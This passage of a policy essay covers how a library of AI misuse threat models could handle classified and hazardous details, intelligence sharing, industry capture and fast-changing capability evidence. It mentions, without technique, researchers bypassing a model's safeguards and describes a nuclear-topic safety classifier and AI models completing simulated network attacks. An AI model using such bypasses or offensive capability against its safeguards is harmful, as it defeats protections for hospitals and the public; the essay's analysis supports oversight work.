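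## Deciding who may read classified and hazardous entries

Any custodian will have to keep parts of the library from most readers, because some details would help criminals, and some come from intelligence agencies, which share them only with people they have vetted. But developers can't test against an entry they aren't allowed to read.

### Four kinds of secret

In the United States, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. Officials must also be able to describe the damage to national security that a leak would cause. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence sources, weaknesses in infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction. A separate order, *Access to Classified Information*, lets government employees read classified material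 only if they have a need to know, have passed a background investigation and have signed a nondisclosure agreement.

A nonprofit custodian might not expect these rules to apply to it. If it used its own money and public sources, officials could not ordinarily classify its entries. But if it worked under a federal contract or grant, staff who thought an entry needed classifying would have to protect it and send it to an agency. The agency would then have 30 days to decide, which is a long time for an entry on coding agents.

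Information about designing and making nuclear weapons has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act restricts this information from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it, and only people the government has cleared may receive it. The courts have never settled how far this restriction binds someone who works out the same information independently.

A developer can usually choose who sees its company secrets, such as unreleased test results, and share them under a contract. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) omits proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses, which the company keeps in a fuller internal version. A library that did the same should give the reason for each omission, because only the details that could help attackers are withheld to prevent harm.

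An information hazard may have no owner, and a biologist who notices a dangerous shortcut can usually tell colleagues about it lawfully. Export controls are the main exception. Hersman points out that a company that shares controlled findings about weapons risks civil and criminal penalties, so staying silent is safer. Even a conversation in a Californian office can count as an export, because US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The custodian would therefore have to check some reviewers' citizenship or residence status before sending them an annex, even if it trusted them.

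### The hospital entry in three tiers

Most of the hospital entry can be public. The table shows how the custodian might divide the rest.

| Field | Public outline | Restricted annex | Classified annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and resources | The five criminals, their money and skills | Patterns in developers' records of misuse | Intelligence on particular gangs |
| Steps | The stages of the attack in general terms | The tasks in the simulated attack | Usually nothing |
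| Step where AI helps | Which stage it is | Where the agent helped most and where it failed | Usually nothing |
| Harm | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
| Evidence | A rating and the reasons for it | Results from unreleased models | Reports that raise or lower the rating |
| Test | Design, number of teams, overall result | Tasks, scoring and network layout | Usually nothing |

Suppose nine of twenty teams reached the clinical systems with the agent, and three of twenty without it. The public outline could include both numbers. A regulator could then see roughly how large the uplift was, without a gang learning what to ask the agent.

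This layout fits American practice. Under the Obama administration's order, officials must mark which portions of a document are classified and, whenever practicable, put a small amount of classified material in an addendum. They may also classify a compilation of harmless facts if the combination reveals something new. A library is a compilation, so someone should review each entry as a whole, and review it again when a newer entry fills a gap in it.

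The custodian can decide between the public and restricted tiers, but only an authorised official can classify anything. The custodian should have the writer of an entry propose a tier and a reviewer who did not help write it make the choice. Under the order, officials who have significant doubts leave information unclassified or choose the lower level. That rule suits the hospital entry, but for a pathogen entry the custodian should choose the restricted tier when in doubt, because it can still release details later but cannot take them back.

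The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The restricted tier needs the same rule, because a developer whose agent did badly in the test would much rather have the result placed in a restricted annex. The tier also needs shorter time limits than the order's, which are ten years by default and sometimes 25, because freely downloadable models may match a restricted result on coding agents within months. Reviewing each restricted annex every six months would be reasonable.

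People with authorised access to classified information can challenge its status before an impartial official or panel, then appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. The order protects them from retribution. Outsiders can ask for a declassification review, but they have to argue about a document they haven't seen. The custodian could let anyone who uses a restricted-tier entry, including the hospital, appeal. The disputed detail would have to stay restricted during the appeal, so the panel would need a deadline. Without one, a developer could keep a bad result hidden just by appealing.

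### Labels for passing information on

A tier determines who may read an annex, but readers also need to know whom they may share it with. Security teams have used the Traffic Light Protocol to specify this for nearly two decades. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, published the current version in August 2022, and CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains its labels.

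| Label | Who may receive the information | Possible use in the library |
|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients only | A briefing on a gang's current plans |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The restricted annex, sent to a developer's testers |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | A warning that a security contractor can pass to hospitals |
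| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Advice for hospital security teams |
| CLEAR | Anyone | The public outline |

The sender chooses the label. The October 2026 guidance on AI incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA, for example, is marked CLEAR. A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows must ask the sender. If a label doesn't define the "community", recipients assume it means people who work in cyber defence, which is about right for the hospital entry but quite wrong for an entry on pathogens.

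The labels are not legally binding and do not override freedom of information laws, so the custodian would also need contracts. It should agree on sharing permissions before it accepts any evidence. If a developer sent a test result marked AMBER+STRICT, the custodian couldn't show it to a regulator without the developer's consent. But CISA notes that recipients may use such information to protect other organisations without sharing the document. For example, a government tester who had read the annex could tell a hospital to fix a weakness without explaining how they knew.

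### A secret list that became a filter

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, have turned some secret knowledge into a product that people without clearances can use. The NNSA began testing Claude for nuclear risks in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

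After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into these two groups, and announced it in August 2025.

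Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to reveal its users' conversations. So Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated artificial ones, more than 300 in all, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the results against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

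The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were therefore missed harmful prompts, and these figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. A set of 300 would contain about 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and only 81 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms among 81 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be more than 3%.

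Even a much lower false alarm rate would matter, because hardly anyone who asks about nuclear subjects wants a bomb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a million such conversations were harmful and the false alarm rate was 1%. The classifier would catch about 95 of the harmful conversations and flag about 10,000 innocent ones. Anthropic ran into this problem when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing current affairs. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified theirs as harmless.

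Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If the same prompts served both purposes, that would inflate the score. Anthropic also reports that the classifier works well on a portion of real traffic, where it caught the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running. However, the company gives no error rates for that traffic.

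Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build something similar with the NNSA. A classifier can't replace a threat model, but the NNSA's list would fit well in a restricted annex. An agency that studies extortion gangs could write a similar list for the hospital entry.

The Frontier Model Forum has also tried to work without secret information. In 2025 it held workshops on nuclear security with a Vienna research centre. Experts at the workshops said that progress on AI and nuclear risks was difficult without highly classified information, so the group concentrated on theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear plants. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* suggests developing shared threat models for these dangers, and tests that use no sensitive or classified information. This could produce a good public outline,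 but details of how plants are protected are often secret too, and the approach leaves out what a thief could do with the material.

### Moving intelligence to developers

The NNSA's list took a year of testing to produce and covered one danger. Several American proposals would set up a regular channel between intelligence agencies and developers.

Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, wants a new AI Threat Fusion Center. It would combine classified intelligence with developers' findings, test models in secret, and judge whether publishing particular data would be hazardous. Companies would report suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and new capabilities, but not identifiable user logs. Hersman would start with biology, where real attacks are rare and no established channel exists.

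Only a small core of staff, all of them US citizens, would have clearances. Everyone else would depend on "tear-line" reports, versions of secret documents written at a lower classification. The center could write the library's classified annexes and give the custodian a tear-line version of each.

Hersman's conditions include firewalls that would stop officials from using the shared data to punish companies, which could cause trouble for a library that regulators use. Suppose a developer told the center that a gang was misusing its agent, the custodian revised the hospital entry as a result, and the EU's AI Office then cited the new version against the same developer. It isn't obvious whether citing the entry would breach the firewall.

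*After Mythos*, a plan by Rosen and Covino from the think tank IAPS, proposes using existing agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates America's spy agencies, would become the hub for information on AI risks. CAISI would contribute companies' reports and outside evaluations, and the hub would send warnings to industry at suitable classification levels. The same office would develop indicators that models were approaching dangerous thresholds, which a custodian could use to decide when to update the library. This arrangement would probably be quicker to set up than Hersman's center, but it would give companies less influence, since Hersman would include them in its governance.

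The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, recommends cheaper steps. CAISI and the national laboratories would continue testing models' chemical and biological abilities with classified datasets, and the Frontier Model Forum could act as a point of contact for security agencies. The custodian of a classified test can publish a model's score while keeping the questions secret. CSET concedes that some intelligence would reveal too much about its source to share at all.

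*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, mostly covers information flowing the other way, from developers to the government. It argues that voluntary sharing already faces hurdles, and that officials should prepare a plan to make sharing and testing compulsory if necessary. It would also give AI companies seats in a planned centre for exchanging information on AI threats. Such sharing would help the custodian fill in an entry's evidence field more than its actor field.

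Hersman's center would help most with a pathogen entry, while CSET's measures are probably enough for the entry on the hospital gang. A custodian outside the United States would get less from any of these plans. Hersman thinks a fully joint international body would take too long to negotiate and prefers links with allies, so a European custodian would receive whatever those governments chose to share.

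### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

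The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein gives two accounts of their finding that are hard to reconcile. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described a grave flaw that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix. Anthropic described a narrow trick that exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

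This was largely a dispute about the baseline, which testers could investigate by trying the same tasks on older models. Anthropic did so over the next two weeks while reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. If that is right, the trick gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from other models.

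Anthropic had the most to gain from that result, although it reports that CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong. The government's case is harder to assess because, as the Cato Institute (2026) pointed out in July, no expert-led evaluation behind the order had been reported. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

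A library could have supplied the comparison much sooner. An entry on this kind of misuse would list the older models that testers should try any newly reported trick on, and Amazon could have put its method in a restricted annex. Anthropic and Amazon already belonged to the confidential exchange run by the Frontier Model Forum, but the government did not. Agreeing in advance who on each side could read the annex would also have helped.

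Some of those readers would have to be foreign nationals. Rozenshtein warns that barring foreign employees from a model may exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it, and an annex open only to US citizens would have the same effect.

Better evidence might not have prevented the order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were still in court. But officials would have had to explain why they were withdrawing a model over something older models could do.

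### Checking what outsiders cannot read

Outsiders can't correct an entry they aren't allowed to read. Suppose the custodian raises its rating of the evidence on the hospital gang from "fair" to "good" because of a classified report. The hospital's insurers would see the new rating but not the reason for it. If the report relied on one unreliable informant, they couldn't find out, and a developer might delay a product because of the higher rating.

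The US government already uses a secret standard of this kind. Under the White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers and researchers see the assessments "as appropriate", and the administration has not published the accompanying testing framework. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that "a standard no one can see is one no company can plan around". It accepts that some technical details may need to stay classified, but argues that the criteria for restricting a model should be public.

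Secrecy also makes it harder to persuade other countries. CSET warns that too much secrecy risks international mistrust and misunderstanding. A French regulator would have little reason to accept a rating based on American intelligence that no French official had seen.

The custodian could reduce these problems by publishing two ratings for each entry, one based on public evidence alone and one based on everything it has. Readers could see from the difference how much they were taking on trust. Cleared reviewers from outside both the custodian and the intelligence agencies could also sign a public statement that the outline fairly reflects the annex. This would be a partial safeguard at best, because few people have both the clearances and the expertise, and many of them will have worked for those agencies.

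For the hospital entry, the two ratings should nearly always match, because most of the evidence is public. If they differ for more than a few months, the custodian should have to either get a tear-line version of the secret evidence or stop relying on it.

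## Securing legitimacy and limiting the influence of assessed firms

Even with two published ratings for each entry, a hospital or regulator would want to know whether the custodian is trustworthy. That depends on how the custodian makes decisions and how much the companies it assesses can influence them.

Political scientists, following Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt, commonly judge an institution's legitimacy by who takes part, whether the procedure is fair and open, and whether the results are good for the people affected. For the hospital entry, this means asking whether anyone who runs a hospital helped write it, whether the developer and the hospital could both respond to the evidence, and whether the entry helps testers catch agents that would make an attack easier.

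Accuracy, legitimacy and speed can conflict. A few expert researchers working in private might write the most accurate entry, but a developer that had to delay a product because of it could fairly complain that nobody had heard its side. A committee with forty delegations might hear everyone but finish after criminals had already begun to act on the threat.

### How companies capture a public body

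In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. The Third Bit blog post *Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains why with the example of an environmental rule worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a handful of companies. Those companies have a strong incentive to fight over the rule, while each citizen loses only a little if they win. A coding agent's developer could send lawyers and engineers to every meeting about the hospital entry, while the patients whose operations a gang might disrupt next year won't know the meetings are happening.

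*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a more demanding test. It counts regulation as captured only if it repeatedly favours the industry over the public, and the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. By that test, an entry that pleased every developer wouldn't be evidence of capture if it was correct.

The most obvious way for assessed firms to gain influence is to fund the custodian or the laboratories of academics who review its entries. Staff movement works more slowly. Agencies tend to hire from the industries they oversee because the technical experts work there, and a reviewer who hopes to join a developer next year may not want to annoy it now. Firms can also control what information the custodian receives. For example, a developer that had run five tests of its agent could send only the three with reassuring results.

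A shared outlook can leave gaps in the library even if developers apply no pressure. If the custodian's staff and the developers' safety teams studied at the same universities and attend the same conferences, they may all imagine the typical attacker as a novice with a chatbot, and none may think of a gang. Carpenter and Moss would call this capture only if companies had cultivated the outlook, but the library would have the same gap either way.

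*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Influence can also push towards stricter rules. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, points out that established companies can benefit from rules that raise their rivals' costs, and that advocacy groups can persuade officials to see a new technology mainly as a source of harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI threatens the income of many professionals, including lawyers. A firm that sells security software to hospitals would also gain from a frightening entry, so the custodian should ask everyone who comments, not only developers, to declare their interests.

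### What capture would look like in the library

If assessed firms captured the library, their influence would probably look like a series of reasonable technical choices. Leaving out a threat would be the easiest choice to overlook, because there would be no entry to object to. For example, a high damage threshold like the Frontier Model Forum's could exclude the hospital entry.

The custodian could also make the attackers too weak or too strong. If it replaced the five criminals with one teenager who had no money and one free afternoon, the agent probably wouldn't help enough to matter. Making the attackers too strong would also hide the agent's uplift, as would recruiting professionals for the test.

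The bar for concern is even easier to adjust. In the invented results for the hospital test, six more teams reached the clinical systems with the agent than without it. Suppose the custodian then announced a bar of seven. Even if seven were reasonable, an outsider couldn't tell whether the custodian had chosen it to keep the current agent's result below the bar. The custodian should therefore publish the bar before anyone runs the test. If it changes the bar later, it should record who proposed the change and whether they had seen the results.

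### Evidence of industry influence

Since no shared library exists, the evidence comes from AI laws and standards. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with policy experts. The lead author, a fellow at RAND, conducted them in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked on American policy, in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers didn't approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models.

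| Route of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) | What it might mean for the library |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering the custodian towards some threats and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings about a draft entry |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding the laboratories of likely reviewers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding unfavourable test results |
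| Status | 7 | Reviewers who defer to a famous engineer on what criminals can do |
| Media capture | 7 | Press coverage that makes a threat look silly |

The researchers made these counts themselves by coding the transcripts. They had shown interviewees a list of possible routes, which may have prompted some of the answers. The counts measure which routes experts considered important, not how often those routes worked. Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy by then, although many were concerned about how much influence companies had.

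The interviewees mostly feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. If the interviewees were right, the custodian should worry more about threats being left out and bars being set too high than about entries meant to burden rivals. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. The hospital's insurers would be at a similar disadvantage when arguing about how to score a simulated attack.

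In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of the 143 members of JTC 21, the committee developing standards for the AI Act, worked for companies or consultancies. The nonprofit campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its count doesn't show what those members argued for. National bodies cast the formal votes, but the experts on the committee write the drafts, so a majority of them can decide much of a standard's content before the vote.

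In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies overwhelm American regulators with technical evidence. They collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many as businesses, so companies may leave arguments that cite sources to the associations that represent them.

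These results are somewhat reassuring about public comments, but less so about influence in general. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that companies have a large advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. A custodian that published every written comment but kept no record of its meetings would disclose companies' weakest form of influence but not their strongest.

### How NIST's guidelines changed after comments

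NIST's guidelines on the misuse of powerful AI models are a useful test case because NIST published two drafts, in July 2024 and January 2025, and many organisations published the letters they sent NIST in between. NIST asks developers to write "threat profiles", which closely resemble library entries. In the second draft, it suggests sharing them with other companies and the public to build "a joint knowledge base".

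Two of the letters came from industry. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) wrote on behalf of its members, and SIIA (2024), a software trade association, on behalf of nearly 400 companies. MIRI (2024), a research nonprofit concerned with the long-term dangers of AI, wanted stricter guidelines. Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), another nonprofit, sent detailed comments in their own names. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) described its earlier requests in a later letter on the second draft.

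| Request | Who made it | What NIST did in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge models by marginal risk, the risk they add to existing tools | Frontier Model Forum, SIIA | Made marginal risk part of the stated scope |
| Address other companies in the supply chain | SIIA, CDT, Schuett and colleagues | Added a section on eight groups, from cloud providers to the public |
| Be franker about the limits of testing | SIIA, MIRI | Added a warning that some objectives may be out of reach for now |
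| Weigh openness against information hazards | Frontier Model Forum, MIRI | Added a note on when not to share threat profiles widely |
| Stop using risk thresholds to decide releases | Schuett and colleagues | Replaced thresholds with a plan that matches safeguards to capabilities |
| Relax the rule against releasing a model until its risks are under control | SIIA | Softened the rule |
| Have outsiders review thresholds, and make them numerical | MIRI | Did neither |
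| Make documentation public by default | MIRI | Did not |

The industry letters match several changes, but so do the other letters. SIIA and MIRI both wanted NIST to admit how immature testing is, so NIST could satisfy both with the same few sentences, though their reasons were nearly opposite. SIIA thought developers shouldn't have to do what the science can't yet support, while MIRI thought so much uncertainty might make it wrong to release powerful models widely.

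The GovAI researchers had argued against relying on risk thresholds, which set limits on the probability and severity of harm, so dropping them may not have been a concession to developers. Schuett and colleagues thought risk estimates were too unreliable to decide whether a model should be released, and preferred thresholds based on what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. NIST kept the link between capabilities and safeguards but didn't tell developers to set capability thresholds, so its document was looser than the researchers had asked for.

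The change to the release rule is closer to what industry wanted. In July, NIST told developers to proceed with a release only if they had adequately managed its risks, and otherwise to consider modifying, delaying or cancelling it. SIIA objected that this would be extremely difficult for any developer. In January, NIST asked developers to choose "appropriate deployment strategies" and removed the option to cancel from that practice. NIST also stopped asking developers to report to independent recipients who could publicise their failings. SIIA had complained more generally that disclosure might expose companies to legal liability.

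Even these matches don't prove that the letters caused the changes. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent feedback. NIST summarised the main changes but didn't explain which comments prompted them. Some of the requests may also simply have been right. In the first draft, NIST already told developers to compare a model with the other tools an attacker could use, so adding the term "marginal risk" mostly gave that comparison a name.

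Organisations with very different aims took some credit for the second draft, though they can't all have been the decisive influence. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI, announced that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. CDT saw several of its own themes in the text, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed changes that matched the group's earlier feedback.

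The absence of a match doesn't rule out influence either. In the first draft, NIST told developers to rely on outside red teams that were "meaningfully independent". In the second, independence became one of several factors to consider, a change neither industry letter had requested. Someone else may have requested it in writing or in a meeting, or NIST's staff may have concluded that there weren't enough independent experts. Readers could probably tell which explanation was right if NIST had published a reply to each request and a record of its meetings.

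### What only the companies know

Developers can reasonably reply that good entries require their unreleased test results and records of misuse. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, partly because it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack.

This knowledge justifies consulting developers, but it is a weak reason to let them decide. Their expertise also has limits. A company may know its coding agent thoroughly but know very little about how extortion gangs recruit or which hospital systems nurses can manage without. CDT suggests that social scientists are often better placed than technical researchers to study how attackers behave, and recommends that developers consult independent experts when they write threat profiles.

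A developer could still refuse to share its results unless it gets a vote. A custodian without legal powers can't prevent this, but it can discourage it by stating in the entry that the developer declined to provide evidence. The custodian should then rely on outside tests and, where those leave doubt, assume that the agent could help the gang. That assumption would give a developer with reassuring results a good reason to share them.

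### Safeguards

A mandatory levy would prevent developers from cancelling their contributions after an unwelcome entry, but it wouldn't remove their influence over the budget. In the United States, drug companies pay fees that fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's work on new medicines. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the agency negotiates with the industry before each renewal. A custodian that had to negotiate in this way might avoid publishing entries that developers would dislike before a renewal. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting the levy with a fixed formula, such as a small share of each developer's revenue from AI models, and giving developers no say in how the custodian spends the money.

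Limits on assessed companies' votes are easy to apply and fairly effective. Suppose a panel of nine approves entries by a two-thirds majority, so an entry needs six votes and any four members can block it. People from the assessed companies would need two allies to block the hospital entry if they held two seats, but none if they held four. The limit must also cover consultants and academics whose main funding comes from developers. Otherwise, companies could fill the remaining seats with people they pay.

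Recusal deals with a narrower problem, a member who has a stake in a particular decision. Anyone who works for the agent's developer or one of its competitors, or owns shares in the developer, should leave before the vote. But excluding everyone who had ever worked for a developer might leave the custodian with nobody who understood coding agents. Excluding people for two or three years after their last job at a developer would be more practical, and recused members could still give evidence on the record.

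The NIST case would have been much easier to judge if NIST had published replies to the comments it received. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the UN, publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts and its authors' responses. American agencies must consider comments on binding rules, but this duty doesn't generally cover voluntary guidance like NIST's.

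But replies can become a formality. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Love suggests that agencies often acknowledge comments to protect a rule from legal challenge. The custodian should therefore state what it changed as well as what it read. It should also publish a list of its meetings with companies. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* notes that campaigns against tobacco and oil companies' influence have called for binding rules on contact between government and industry.

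Recorded dissent helps when a panel gets a decision wrong, because later reviewers can see who disagreed and why. If the hospital's insurers thought a difference of four teams should cause alarm, the entry could include their argument beside the panel's choice of seven. Developers would want the same right, and might quote their dissent as an excuse to ignore the entry. The custodian can't prevent this, but it can publish the dissenters' names and employers so readers know who is objecting.

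An outside appeal gives the losing side an alternative to approaching the press or a friendly minister. Neither the custodian nor the developers should appoint the appeal panel. Hospitals and independent researchers must be able to appeal too. If only companies could, appeals would correct entries that were too strict but not those that were too lenient. The entry should remain in force during the appeal, because otherwise a developer could sell its agent for months just by filing one.

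These safeguards do little about an outlook that panel members share. A panel could follow every rule and still overlook the gang because all nine members had spent their careers in AI. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, which would widen the pool of people who can challenge developers. In the meantime, the custodian could give permanent seats to people who know the harms, such as a hospital security manager or a police officer who investigates extortion.

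### Acceptance in other countries

Even a fair panel in Washington or London would look foreign to most of the world. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, addresses this by letting governments take part without letting them delete findings they dislike. For its first full edition, in January 2025, thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but independent experts kept control of the text. However, the report summarises research and doesn't provide threat models detailed enough to test against.

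The UN has a body with wider membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The same limit would suit the library's reviewers because it would stop any single developer from dominating them. The panel's job is to produce annual assessments that inform policy without prescribing it, so it would be a poor choice to maintain an entry on coding agents, but it could nominate reviewers for the public outlines or members of the appeal panel.

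American support may be hard to get. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and one other country voted against them. Most of the developers in question are American, and the US government's own testing institute has instructions to promote American dominance of standards. A custodian that relied heavily on the UN might win the trust of many governments but lose the cooperation of the companies with the newest agents.

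Countries could share an entry's test, attack steps and description of the gang, and each set its own threshold for alarm. France might treat a difference of four teams as alarming, while the United States might set its threshold at seven. Developers would find this less convenient than a single threshold, but they could run one test for both countries, and each government would have to defend its choice to its own hospitals.

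## Keeping entries up to date

An entry that is accurate when a fair panel approves it can mislead readers a few months later. A statement that coding agents can't yet do something may even become false before the custodian publishes it.

### How long claims lasted in 2026

The custodian could have published the hospital entry in March 2026 with a note that no publicly released model had completed an attack on even a small, weakly defended company network. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on that kind of network.

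A corrected entry might have added that models still failed on AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower. That claim would have been out of date within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The improvement came from a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, so a custodian that watched only for new models would have missed it.

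AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected company network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. But GPT-6 Astra solved the network in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and the five criminals could afford either amount.

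These results don't show that the gang could buy access to GPT-6.2 Astra and shut down a hospital. AISI had switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains the other caveats. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but no security team was watching the network and responding. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, though without login credentials.

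A hospital with a good security team might therefore stop an agent that can beat Zero Energy. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, reports that the model had no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% for evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. But AISI describes its own results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and a regional hospital may have nobody watching its network at night.

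Even with these caveats, the hospital entry would need more than a new sentence, because version 1.0 assumes that the gang does most of the work and gets help with one step. If an agent can manage the middle of the attack alone, the gang's ignorance of hospital networks matters much less, and one criminal might be able to carry out the attack.

### How fast capability is growing

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single earlier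 model is left out.

The trend is similar for software tasks. METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024.

Both organisations have had trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements, which add much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations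 useful, so people will probably need to write the library's tests for now.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such trends exaggerate what AI can do in real work. At 80% reliability, task lengths extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times those Google found in its own. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Naam's figures come from research work, not hacking, but an attack on a real hospital would be messy too. It seems sensible to plan for a doubling every 4.7 months and check whether the plan would still make sense if doubling took eight months.

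### How old an entry is when someone reads it

Suppose the custodian takes L months to draft and approve an entry after gathering the evidence, and publishes a new release every T months. The evidence is L months old on the day of release and reaches its maximum age, L + T months, just before the next release. If people consult the entry at a steady rate, the evidence is on average L + T/2 months old when they read it.

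If task length doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(A/D) by the time the evidence is A months old. The table shows this growth for three kinds of publication, with all ages in months.

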